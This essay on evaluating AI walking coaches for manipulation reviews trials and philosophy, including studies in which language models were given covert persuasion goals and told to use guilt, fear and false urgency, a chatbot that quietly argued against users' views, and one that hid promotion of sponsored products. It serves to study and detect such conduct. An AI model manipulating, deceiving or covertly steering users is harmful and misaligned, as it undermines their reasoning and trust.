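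This average can change because people respond differently or because the model writes different messages. Suppose a plain reminder adds 40 steps and an alarming one adds 100. If the model writes alarming messages 10% of the time and plain ones otherwise, the average gain is 46 steps. If an update raises the alarming share to 30%, the average gain rises to 58. The coach would appear to have improved by a quarter, although neither kind of message had become more effective. Researchers could find the reason only if they had saved the messages.

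Some systems vary the format of an exercise as well as its wording. In *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions*, Bhattacharjee, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a system that designs a stress exercise for each user and chooses its format, such as writing, audio or timed steps. In a single session with 237 people, it reduced stress more than a language-model tool limited to one technique (p = .02). The result supports the system as a whole, but it is unclear whether the exercises or the formats made the difference.

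The user's replies also shape the treatment. Jörke and colleagues noticed that many Bloom users drifted into one-word answers as the questions became repetitive, which gave the model less information to work with. The coaching then gets worse, which gives users more reason to be bored. Researchers should therefore compare people by the version they were randomly assigned, not by the length of their conversations, and treat everything that happens in a conversation as an outcome.

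Sweetch's manufacturer was free to update the product during its trial, and added meal tracking and a library of educational content while people were taking part. In a micro-randomized trial, an update in week four could be mistaken for habituation if the new messages are worse, or for recovery if they are better. Researchers can avoid this by keeping one version of the model throughout. If the provider is about to withdraw that version, they can move a randomly chosen half of the users to the new one a few weeks early and compare the halves.

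Human checks were also part of the treatment. In the Beijing trial, a researcher read every personalized suggestion before it went out. Silacci and colleagues reviewed all of Alex's chats weekly. A company that copies the software without these checks offers something the trials did not test.

### Randomizing a feature or an instruction

A trial can still isolate one part of an AI system if it randomizes that part and lets the wording vary. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* did this with 25 psychotherapy students, who practised by speaking with simulated patients over five weeks. After each session, the system chose one of four review activities with equal probability. The activities differed in whether they showed AI feedback and in whether they asked students to reflect on the whole session or on particular things they had said.

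| Review activity | Rated usefulness out of 7, compared with the first row (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Whole session, no AI feedback | 4.61 |
| Particular statements, no AI feedback | 0.55 lower (−2.18 to 1.08) |
| Whole session, AI feedback | 0.05 higher (−0.91 to 1.02) |
| Particular statements, AI feedback | 1.29 higher (0.29 to 2.29) |

The feedback was different every time, but students were randomly assigned to see it or not, so the comparison is sound. By the best estimates, feedback added almost nothing when students reflected on the whole session and 1.84 points when they reflected on particular statements. A trial that varied only whether students saw feedback would have averaged these two effects and missed the difference.

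The ratings cover only 91 of the 171 practice sessions, and they measure whether students found the activity useful. The researchers also used software to score four skills, including the use of strong questions. Students used fewer strong questions in the session after the most highly rated activity. The researchers suggest that students may have been trying other techniques. The drop could also be due to chance, since there were several tests, or students may have liked an activity that didn't improve their skills.

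The trial also recorded what students did with the AI's suggestions. In 17 cases where they reconsidered a statement with AI feedback, they combined the suggestion with their own words ten times, copied it five times and kept their original twice. These numbers are small and come from the minority who completed the reflection. But a coach could also record how users respond to its suggestions, for example whether they adapt a proposed exercise plan or accept it whole.

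At each available decision point, a walking coach could choose at random between staying silent, instructing the model to write a reminder, and instructing it to ask an open question about the day. Researchers would store the choice, its probability, the model version and the full text. They would also have to check how often the model followed the instructions. For example, 90% of the messages written under the question instruction might contain an open question, but so might 20% of those written under the reminder instruction. If a question adds 30 more steps than a reminder, the average difference between the two instructions will be only (0.9 − 0.2) × 30 = 21 steps.

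Researchers testing Bloom could sometimes choose the conversational strategy at random instead of letting an AI agent choose it. They would have to limit the options to strategies that make sense at that moment, because a cheerful question would be a poor response to someone who has just mentioned chest pain.

In the trial by Song and colleagues, participants rated messages about the benefits of activity higher than messages about the harms of inactivity. How the message type is chosen affects whether researchers can estimate its effect. When chance or a bandit algorithm picks the type, researchers can know the probability of each choice and estimate the effect. When a language model picks the type based on what someone has written, nobody knows that probability, and the model may send warnings mainly to people who are already discouraged.

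### Whether a change of belief is a benefit

Jörke and colleagues see the shift in beliefs among Bloom's users as a possible early sign of lasting change, based on a theory that people come to see more advantages in exercise before they take it up for good. The step counts provide slight support for this. Each week, the group with the language model gained 229 daily steps relative to the other group (rough interval −40 to 500). If that trend continued and the first group's average shortfall of 692 steps was exact, it would overtake the other in week five or six. But the trial ended after four weeks, and neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

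Beliefs also don't reliably lead to action. Li and colleagues cite a study in which conversations with a chatbot strengthened people's intentions. The gains had disappeared 45 days later, and these people did not report acting on their intentions any more than others did.

The shift could help people even if they never become more active. Someone who stops berating herself over a missed session is better off in a way her watch can't measure, and Jörke and colleagues cite evidence that positive beliefs about exercise are themselves good for health. This argument is more convincing when the belief is true. One Bloom user rightly came to see digging holes in the garden as exercise, but someone who decides that walking around her kitchen is all the exercise she needs has probably been reassured too much.

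Both groups became more active, so both had good reason to think better of their activity. The extra 0.4 points in the language-model group may also have had a basis, since the share of people who reached 150 minutes a week rose by 43 percentage points in that group and 30 in the other. Comparing each person's change in belief with the change in activity recorded by their wearable would show whether the coach made people's beliefs more accurate or only more comfortable.

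Reassurance may also hold people back, because a person who believes she already does enough has less reason to do more. One user complained that "the AI kind of was talking me out of doing the work", and another that the chatbot accepted whatever goal she named. These are only two people's remarks, but they are consistent with the best estimate, which is that steps rose less with the language model. People may also give more positive survey answers after four weeks of friendly encouragement because they have learned the coach's way of talking about exercise.

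A trial could test this by randomizing one of the coach's instructions, such as to tell people that their current activity counts, and following their beliefs and activity for a year. It would have to be much larger than Bloom's. Judging by Bloom's standard error, it would need about 880 people to detect a difference of 300 steps a day with 80% power.

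## How manipulation can be told from help in measurable terms

Since step counts can't separate an honest coach from a manipulative one, evaluators first have to decide what counts as manipulation, and philosophers disagree about that. Suppose the woman at the desk gets one of these messages at 12.30:

- "You've been sitting since nine, and you told us your back hurts less on days when you walk." Both statements are true.
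- "Your children need a healthy mother. Please don't let them down again today."
- "Three of your friends are following your steps today." In fact, nobody is.

### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, without that person being aware of it or able to discover it easily. Deception is one way to do this. On this account, the message about friends is manipulative because it works only as long as the user doesn't know that nobody is watching. The message about her back isn't manipulative, because she can weigh the reason for herself.

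The guilt-laden plea is harder to classify because the user can see that the coach is trying to make her feel guilty. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use guilt openly have usually tried to hide the tactic and failed. They say that manipulation, strictly speaking, succeeds only when its target is unaware of it. The plea would therefore not manipulate a user who recognizes the tactic.

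Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, disagrees that manipulation must be hidden. In one counterexample, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, although his tactic is obvious. Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on the target. If two users get the same message and only one sees through it, the coach would have manipulated only the other. A company might then conclude that it should teach users to be more alert instead of changing its messages.

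The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at the state of mind that the influence produces. Accounts of this type treat manipulation as an attempt to get someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, too much attention to something unimportant, or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). The message about friends produces a false belief. The plea is manipulative if the guilt it produces is excessive, which it probably is, because a mother who skips one lunchtime walk has hardly wronged her children. If she had promised to walk a sick neighbour's dog, some guilt would be appropriate, and reminding her of the promise would be fair.

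Nagging fits this account less well. Someone may go for a walk just to stop her phone buzzing, without any false belief or unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle therefore added acting against one's own better judgement as a second kind of mistake. If she thinks she should finish her report but goes out to stop the messages, the pressure has led her to make this mistake. Whether manipulative pressure always works this way is still disputed.

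On Klenk's account, manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do something and doesn't care whether the chosen method shows that person any reasons they may have for doing it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk later drops the word "carelessness", because it suggested that manipulators are lazy, and calls this the indifference view. On this view, influence can be manipulative whether or not good reasons exist. A designer may sincerely believe that a walk would do a user good, but still manipulate the user by choosing a plea only because it gets people out of their chairs.

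Suppose software tries thousands of messages and keeps whichever produces the most steps. It may send the true remark about her back one day and an invented statistic the next. On this account, even the true remark would be manipulative, because the software would have sent it whether or not it showed her a reason. Klenk suspects that manipulation in this broad sense is often permissible.

| Message | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference to reasons |
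|---|---|---|---|
| True reason about her back | no | no | only if the system would have sent it anyway |
| Guilt-laden plea | only if she doesn't notice the tactic | yes, if the guilt is excessive | yes, if the system chose it only because it works |
| False claim about friends | yes | yes | yes |

The false claim is manipulative on all three accounts, so an evaluation can safely start with claims like it. Judging the other two messages requires different kinds of evidence. Evaluators would have to ask the user what she noticed, compare her feelings with the facts, and examine how the system chooses its messages.

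Susser and colleagues and Klenk also consider what the manipulator intends or cares about. Whether software can intend anything is disputed, but evaluators can find out what a company set its software to do. A company that sets its coach to maximize users' steps and never checks whether the messages are true shows the indifference Klenk describes.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition can cover everything people call manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Barnhill's suggestion that, for many practical purposes, it is more useful to identify the feature that prompted the accusation and ask whether it is objectionable. Evaluators can follow this advice by reporting how often a coach makes false claims, plays on guilt or hides its methods, even if readers disagree about which of these count as manipulation.

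### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm comes from how the influence works, and they hold that manipulation always causes it because manipulation undermines the person's ability to reason. Outcome harm comes from the result, and manipulation causes it only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. The invented coach with the "danger zone" caused process harm even though its users' blood pressure fell. An honest coach can cause outcome harm without process harm, for example if a user follows sensible advice to walk and slips on ice.

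Process harm can matter even when nobody ends up worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. This may be justified, but helping her without manipulation still seems better. The case for a manipulative walking coach is much weaker, because less is at stake and an honest reminder may work just as well.

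Defenders of nudges, small changes in how people encounter a choice, often judge them by another standard. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". For a walking coach, the test is whether the user is glad to be walking more, which keeps the company from imposing its own idea of a good life on her.

The economist Robert Sugden objects that people may have no stable judgement for this standard to rely on, since their preferences can depend on the situation in which they are asked. She may be glad of the walk at one o'clock and regret it at six, when her report is late, and it isn't obvious which answer should count. The coach may also change the judgement itself. After six months of praise for walking, she may approve of the coach because she has adopted its priorities, although without it she would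 have been just as content to spend her lunch breaks reading. Even a stable judgement about the outcome doesn't cover how the coach achieved it, because she can be glad of the walks and still object that it lied to her.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act requires evidence about both process and outcome. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if three conditions hold. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The result must be significant harm to them or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it. A separate clause prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results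 or is likely.

The false claim about friends might well meet the other conditions, but a lunchtime walk rarely does anyone significant harm. A coach could therefore comply with this article while manipulating its users under all three accounts of manipulation. Other laws, such as consumer protection law, may prohibit the lie.

### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to measure process and outcome separately. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in total, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

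All participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, for instance, they rated their support for police use of live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a riskier one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one of which worked better but had more side effects.

The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as persuading them to favour the riskier fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues. In the second group, the model also had a covert goal, but the researchers didn't instruct it to use the cues and told it not to deceive people or invent information. The third group had no AI and read information cards that also favoured one side.

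After at least five exchanges with the model, or after the cards, people gave their view again. They could then commit in principle by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. They could also commit money by giving up part of their bonus to support a campaign or try a supplement, or by staking an extra bonus on their investment plan. The researchers explained at the end that the campaigns, funds and supplements did not exist.

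The following percentages come from the published counts. "Changed sides" means that people began on the opposite side from the model or the cards and crossed the midpoint of the scale. "Strengthened view" means that people began neutral or in agreement and moved at least halfway to full agreement.

| Outcome | Told to use manipulative cues | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
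| Policy: strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: donated money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: staked money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In policy and finance, the model changed people's views more than the cards did, whether or not it was instructed to use manipulative cues. It also got more people to sign a petition (40% with the instruction and 39% without it, against 34% with the cards). Its effect on money was clear only in finance, where the odds of staking the bonus were 1.52 times as high as with the cards when the model had the instruction (95% interval 1.28 to 1.81), and 1.38 times as high when it had only the covert goal (1.16 to 1.63).

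This does not show that the model led people into bad investments, because staking the money could be a sensible choice. The researchers told participants that the staked bonus could double, stay the same or halve. If these outcomes were equally likely, people would gain 17% on average.

### Weaker results in health

When given only a covert goal, the model did no better than the cards at changing people's preferences about supplements, and worse at strengthening them. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of the work, reports that the AI was least effective on health.

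Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it duller to talk to. People in the health experiments rated it less knowledgeable and more repetitive than people in the policy and finance experiments did. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users. They led 46% of people to change sides, compared with 31% in policy and 35% in finance. The weak health result may therefore be due as much to the persuasive cards as to the model's safety training or users' resistance.

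Comparing the two AI groups gives better evidence about manipulation, because both groups had a conversation. Only three of the 12 such comparisons showed a significant difference, and two of those were in health. When the model was told to use manipulative cues, 55% of people changed sides about the supplements, compared with 41% when it had only the covert goal. Telling the AI to manipulate thus made the most difference in health, the subject in which it looked weakest overall.

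### More cues without clearly more success

The researchers also counted eight manipulative cues, but only in the policy conversations. The cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparagement of a group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt their sources of information, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when it had been told to use them and in 8.8% when it had not.

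With more than three times as many cues, only slightly more people changed sides (49% against 46%). A rough interval for the difference runs from −3 to 10 percentage points, so the extra cues may have had a modest effect or none. People whose conversations included appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's view, while those who heard a group disparaged or their sources questioned were more likely to.

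These correlations do not prove that guilt backfires. The researchers did not randomize individual cues, so the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests.

The 8.8% rate matters to anyone who builds a coach because that model was not told to manipulate. In further conversations with simulated users, a model told to help the user decide used manipulative cues in 1.9% of its responses. The rate was 22.3% for a model given a covert goal and 64.5% for one told to manipulate. Rates were higher with simulated users than with real ones, but the pattern suggests that giving a model an outcome to push for is enough to produce some manipulative cues. A company that tells its coach to get people walking should therefore check for them.

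### What a single conversation leaves out

Each person in the DeepMind study had one conversation and gave a new view straight afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the new beliefs lasted or whether people would become wary after a month of such conversations. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

The researchers also chose the model's goals, which is a good way to test what a model can do but doesn't show how often it would manipulate people in ordinary use. A walking coach usually pursues a goal the user has already accepted, and a person who moves towards that goal may simply have heard a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because it counts honest persuasion as well as manipulation.

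They also found large differences between India and the other two countries, and concluded that results from one country may not hold in another. This caution is sensible, but the comparison pooled all three groups, including people who only read cards. It therefore shows that people in India changed their views and spent money at different rates from people in the other two countries, but not whether the AI influenced them more or less.

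### Counting cues

Cue counts measure the process directly, and a company can collect them before any user sees a message. But their accuracy depends on the scoring. The DeepMind team used a language model as the judge. It agreed with experts 95% of the time on clear examples, but with lay raters only 57% of the time on difficult ones, which were mostly responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

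Experts did not provide a firm standard for the difficult cases either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they scored 0.15 with the judge and slightly below zero with the lay raters. The gap between 8.8% and 30.3% is probably too wide to be a scoring error, but the exact rates are uncertain.

A rate per response can also understate how likely a user is to encounter a cue. If cues occurred independently, a conversation with five responses would contain at least one cue 37% of the time at a rate of 8.8%, and 84% of the time at 30.3%. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

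A judge also cannot always recognize manipulation from the text alone. "Your blood pressure was dangerously high this morning" is a useful warning if the monitor showed 190 and a fabrication if it showed 120. To evaluate a coach, the judge would need the user's data as well as the message. It would also need a category for plain falsehoods, because the DeepMind list covers false promises and invented dangers but not, for example, a made-up statistic about the benefits of walking.

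Running the coach on two copies of a user's record, as in the test for refusals, would also test for manipulation as Klenk describes it. In one copy, the user has said that walking helps her back, and in the other, that it makes no difference. If the coach mentions the benefit to her back both times, it is ignoring whether the reason applies to her.

### Whether users endorse the influence

A coach can change what users decide without the change showing in how much they say they trust or like it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 US adults with stock market experience ranked three unnamed drug companies as investments, discussed them with a language model and ranked them again. The researchers had assigned the model one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of the person's own choice, and the model presented it as its own judgement.

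For half of the participants, the model tailored its arguments to personal details such as their job, income, household and values. The tailoring did not affect the evidence or the assigned ranking. Among people given tailored arguments, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others, and the odds of moving further towards the model's ranking were about twice as high (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). However, people's stated likelihood of investing moved towards the model's favourite by about the same amount with and without tailoring.

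People's ratings did not detectably differ on the quality and correctness of the model's advice, its intelligence, its likeability, two kinds of trust or their willingness to use it again. A company that relied on such ratings would not have noticed that tailoring was changing decisions.

However, people who got tailored arguments did notice the influence, rating the AI's effect on their decision at 5.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 for the others. Asking people whether the AI affected their choice was therefore more informative than asking whether they trusted it. But their ratings can't show whether the influence was manipulative, since someone who has just heard a relevant reason should also report an effect. The participants also didn't know that the model would have argued just as firmly for a different ranking.

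The ratings in the DeepMind policy experiments were similarly uninformative. People rated the model almost as helpful when it had been told to manipulate them (4.24 out of five) as when it had not (4.25), and only slightly less balanced (3.50 compared with 3.70).

Endorsement is a better measure than liking, provided the user knows how the coach influenced her. Evaluators might tell her that nobody was following her steps, and that the system said otherwise because the claim had got other people walking, then ask whether she would accept such messages. Many users who liked the coach would presumably say no. She would probably still accept the remark about her back after the same kind of explanation.

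A coach can also distort what a user endorses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, among manipulative tactics, making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on the manipulator's advice. A coach that did this well might earn her endorsement. To guard against this, before a user first tries the coach, evaluators can ask her which methods she would accept, and ask again after she has stopped using it for some weeks. If her answers agree, Sugden's objection has less force in her case. If they differ, reporting the change is more honest than picking one answer as her real view.

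### Whether users feel free to decide

Researchers also measure experienced autonomy by asking people in questionnaires how far they agree with statements such as "I felt free to decide whether to walk." Such a scale would probably detect the guilt-laden plea, because people tend to notice when they are being pressured. It might also detect nagging, which a fact-check of the messages would miss. Overrides can add evidence of pressure, though they have other causes.

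The scale is much worse at detecting hidden influence. A woman who goes for a walk because her coach falsely told her that three friends are following her steps may still feel entirely free. If evaluators used only this scale, a coach could improve its score by replacing open pressure with better deception.

*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that people can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, not just feel that way, so researchers who claim that a technology reduces autonomy need to test that claim separately. In the case of the abusive partner, for example, the manipulation helps a woman carry out her own decision. A score for users' autonomy is therefore useful in evaluating a coach, but it can't replace a measure of manipulation.

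### Whether the effect survives disclosure

If an influence works only because it is hidden, it should stop working when people learn about it. Evaluators can test this by comparing the effect of a message with and without an explanation of how it works. These invented figures show the extra steps people take in the next half hour:

| Message | Without an explanation | With an explanation | Share of the effect that survives |
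|---|---|---|---|
| True reason | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Guilt-laden plea | 70 | 60 | 86% |
| False claim about friends | 80 | 10 | 13% |

The test clearly identifies the false claim. The true reason also loses a little of its effect, perhaps because people find the explanation tedious or off-putting, so a small drop is not a sign of manipulation. But the plea passes almost as well as the true reason, because its tactic was never hidden. If a message still works after its tactic is disclosed, that is good evidence against hidden influence, but it does little to rule out pressure.

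The content of the explanation also matters, because a label that says "written by AI" would not change the belief about the friends. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which a message still persuaded people after they learned that it came from a language model or was matched to their personality. In another experiment, warning people that a writing assistant was biased did not eliminate its effect on their attitudes. Such results would not show that a company's messages were harmless, since people may know that a message is designed to persuade them and still lack the knowledge to judge its argument. In the Rahman study, people with less investment experience reported more influence, which may reflect this lack of knowledge, although they did not respond significantly more to the tailoring itself.

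### Whether users regret what they did

Regret has the advantage that evaluators can measure it after the moment of persuasion has passed. But people regret decisions for many reasons. If it rains, a user may regret a walk that the coach recommended honestly. She may also never regret a walk she was persuaded to take for an imaginary audience, because nobody told her the audience wasn't real. Simple regret therefore reflects luck and ignorance as well as manipulation.

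A more useful measure is how much her regret changes when she learns how the coach persuaded her. Susser and colleagues observe that people feel "played" when they discover that someone has manipulated them. If she was happy with the walk until she learned that the friends were invented, the discovery explains the change better than the weather does. She may still be glad she exercised, so evaluators should ask separately whether she regrets the walk and whether she resents the method.

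The DeepMind study came close to collecting this evidence. Its participants answered questions about the model and then watched a video explaining the experiment. If the researchers had asked them again afterwards whether they stood by their choices, the answers would have shown how many of the changed views depended on participants not knowing the model's goal.

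## A trial design that tests an AI coach for manipulation

Researchers could test an AI coach for manipulation by randomizing three things in one trial: whether the coach sends a message, whether the message gives reasons or applies pressure, and whether users know the coach's goal. The design below is a proposal built from existing methods. A short search of preprints and medical journals found no micro-randomized trial that tests an AI system for manipulation.

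The trial closest to this design, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), gave 3,160 US voters a general-purpose chatbot. For a randomly chosen group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, their views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations.

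This result is only weak reassurance about coaches. The chatbot had to wait for an opening to bring up basic income, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never had a conversation that mentioned it, whereas a walking coach sends its messages unasked. Velez and colleagues also assigned each person to one version for the whole eight weeks, so they couldn't compare how the same person responded to different kinds of message.

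### What users would receive

Suppose 200 adults use a walking coach for 90 days, with three decision points a day at hours they choose. If they are available at 70% of these points, the trial has 200 × 90 × 3 × 0.7 = 37,800 randomized points. At each one, the system has an equal chance of sending a message or sending nothing. If it sends a message, it also randomly selects the language model's system instruction, which is either to give a reason or to apply mild pressure.

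A message with a reason might be "You've been sitting since nine, and you told us your back hurts less on days when you walk." A message with pressure might be "You said you'd walk today. Don't let yourself down now." Both kinds of message have to be true, so the trial can't show how well lies would work, but evaluators can look for lies by checking messages against users' data.

Researchers have randomized the style of messages before. In HeartSteps II, Spruijt-Metz and colleagues had the system choose each morning between sending no motivational message (probability 3/7) and sending one of four differently framed messages (probability 1/7 each). *The effect of need supportive text messages on motivation and physical activity* describes a trial that compared neutral texts with texts meant to support people's own motivation.

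The two system instructions should differ only in how they persuade. If the messages that apply pressure are also ruder, the trial can't separate the effect of pressure from that of rudeness. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes a chatbot that disapproved of what the user had done but stayed polite and empathetic, so a model can change its position without changing its tone.

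Researchers should also test the instructions on the same user histories before the trial, and keep checking once it starts. With the first draft of Velez and colleagues' instructions, the chatbot raised basic income in eight of 40 test conversations when it was meant to argue for the policy and in two of 40 when it was meant to argue against it. They revised the instructions until the rates were 30% and 23%, but in the first week of the trial, the chatbot raised the subject with 29% of one group and 16% of the other.

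Each Monday, the trial also randomizes whether the coach states its purpose that week. The statement could read, "This coach is trying to get you to walk more. Some messages give you a reason. Others push you, because pushing gets many people to walk. The company earns money if you keep your subscription." In the other weeks, users get a notice of similar length about how the step counter works.

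Telling people they are dealing with an AI would not be enough. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The shift was 6.3 points when they also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included its aim and an order to hide it.

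Comparing two further groups of 200 shows the coach's effect over the whole period. One group gets the coach as the company plans to sell it, with a fixed policy, and the other gets the same app without messages.

### What researchers would measure

The proximal outcome is whether the user starts a walk of at least ten minutes in the next hour. Researchers should set this threshold in advance, and high enough to exclude incidental walking such as a trip to the kitchen.

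To measure endorsement, the app picks one evening in three at random, shows the user one of that day's messages and asks whether, on reflection, she is glad the coach sent it. About 27% of days will have no message to ask about. If users answer 60% of the time, the trial will collect about 2,600 ratings. If 70% are favourable, the difference in the share of favourable ratings between messages that give reasons and messages that apply pressure will have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Researchers should analyse these ratings separately for weeks with and without the statement of purpose.

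The third measure is overrides. Users can pause or mute the coach at any time, and researchers count how often they do so in the 24 hours after each randomization.

Before the trial, each user writes down her goals and the methods she would accept. She might write that she wants to walk on weekday lunchtimes, except when she is eating with colleagues, and that she doesn't want the coach to make her feel guilty. Raters who don't know which messages she got can then judge whether each walk served those goals. If the coach gets her to walk out of a lunch with colleagues, it has increased her step count against her stated wishes.

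On day 90 the messages stop, but the watch keeps counting steps for four more weeks. Researchers then ask users about regret. They could use the Decision Regret Scale, a validated five-item questionnaire used in *Would I regret being different?* (2025), but its total score doesn't show whether the coach caused the regret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) counts such regret in AI conversations only when the person links it to the AI's influence, for instance by saying that she followed the AI's judgement over her own. The researchers then tell users which of the messages they received applied pressure, and ask the same questions again.

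### How precise the results would be

Suppose users go for a walk after 30% of decision points. Each outcome is a yes or a no, with variance 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the outcomes are independent, the standard error of a comparison between several sets of decision points is

$$SE=\sqrt{\sum_c\frac{0.21}{n_c}}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of decision points in set $c$. To compare messages with silence, there are two sets of 18,900, so the standard error is √(2 × 0.21 ÷ 18,900) = 0.0047, or about half a percentage point.

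To measure how disclosure changes the effect of a message, researchers calculate the difference in outcomes between messages and silence, once for weeks with the disclosure statement and once for weeks without it. They then subtract one difference from the other. This requires four sets of 9,450 points each.

| Comparison | Sets of decision points | Standard error (points) | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection (points) |
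|---|---|---|---|
| Message against silence | 2 × 18,900 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Pressure against reasons | 2 × 9,450 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| How disclosure changes the effect of a message | 4 × 9,450 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| How disclosure changes the difference between pressure and reasons | 4 × 4,725 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

The real errors would be larger, partly because the 37,800 decision points come from only 200 people, who will react differently to disclosure. If the change in the last row varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, that variation alone contributes 15 ÷ √200 = 1.1 points and raises the standard error from 1.3 to 1.7. If a quarter of the decision points are also lost because people leave or take off their watches, the standard error reaches 1.9, and the trial could reliably detect only changes of about five points or more.

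Correlation between one person's outcomes matters less for testing the message than for testing the disclosure. Lin and Qian call it generally unrealistic to assume that outcomes close together in time are unrelated, but in their simulations the planned sample size still worked well when outcomes were correlated. However, they randomized at every decision point, while disclosure here stays the same for a week. A week of flu or fine weather can therefore affect all the decision points under one disclosure statement, and researchers should simulate this before they settle on 200 people.

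If some users misunderstood the disclosure, the trial would measure a smaller effect from it. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reports that in several studies, about half the participants or fewer could correctly answer a simple question about a disclosure they had been shown. Suppose half the users understand the disclosure, and it reduces the effect of a message by four points among them and not at all among the rest. The trial will then show a drop of only two points. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many decision points.

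Researchers should therefore test the statement's wording before the trial. They should not exclude users who misunderstand it during the trial, because the other weeks would have no matching exclusion.

The comparison between the fixed policy and no messages is much less precise because each person counts only once. Judging by the published interval for daily steps in the blood pressure trial myBPmyLife, a trial with 200 people per group could reliably detect a difference of about 800 steps a day. The whole myBPmyLife program added an estimated 489 steps a day, and detecting a gain that size would take about 550 people per group.

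### How to read the results

These invented results show the share of decision points after which users went for a walk:

| | Purpose not stated | Purpose stated |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 28% | 28% |
| Reasons | 34% | 33% |
| Pressure | 38% | 31% |

Pressure works four points better than reasons when users don't get the statement and two points worse when they do, a drop of six points. If the standard error is 1.9, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about two points to about ten. Reasons lost only one point, so general annoyance at the statement is unlikely to explain the change. Users could already see the pressure, so they learned from the statement only why the coach applied it. They may have taken "Don't let yourself down" as concern for them until they learned that the system sent it because such lines get people walking.

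| Pattern | Most likely reading | Rival explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages increase walking, users endorse them, and the effect survives disclosure | The coach helps | The coach has changed what users approve of | Compare with the goals and methods they wrote down before the trial |
| The effect vanishes when the coach states its purpose | The influence depended on users not knowing its purpose | The statement irritated users | Check whether reasons lose as much of their effect as pressure |
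| App use or renewals rise, but users get no closer to their own goals | The coach serves the operator, the company that runs it | Users' goals take longer to reach | Follow users for longer and randomize what profits the operator |
| Pressure works best when users are tired or low | The coach exploits weak moments | Users need encouragement most at such moments | Check whether reasons also work best then, and whether users endorse those walks |

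The first pattern is good evidence for the messages that give reasons. It is weaker evidence for pressure, which can still work after disclosure. Researchers should therefore also check that pressure doesn't increase overrides.

When a company profits from the same thing the user wants, it is hard to identify effects that serve the company. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the company's interest from the user's. One in five products was randomly selected to be sponsored, so the sponsored products were no better than the others on average. People using a search page chose a sponsored product 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. People using a chatbot that promoted the sponsored products and concealed that it was doing so chose one 40.7% of the time.

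A walking coach could offer five similar routes, one of which passes a café that pays the company. If the system randomly chooses which route that is for each user, about 20% of walks should follow it. A much larger share would show that the coach steers people for the company's benefit, even if every walk is good for them.

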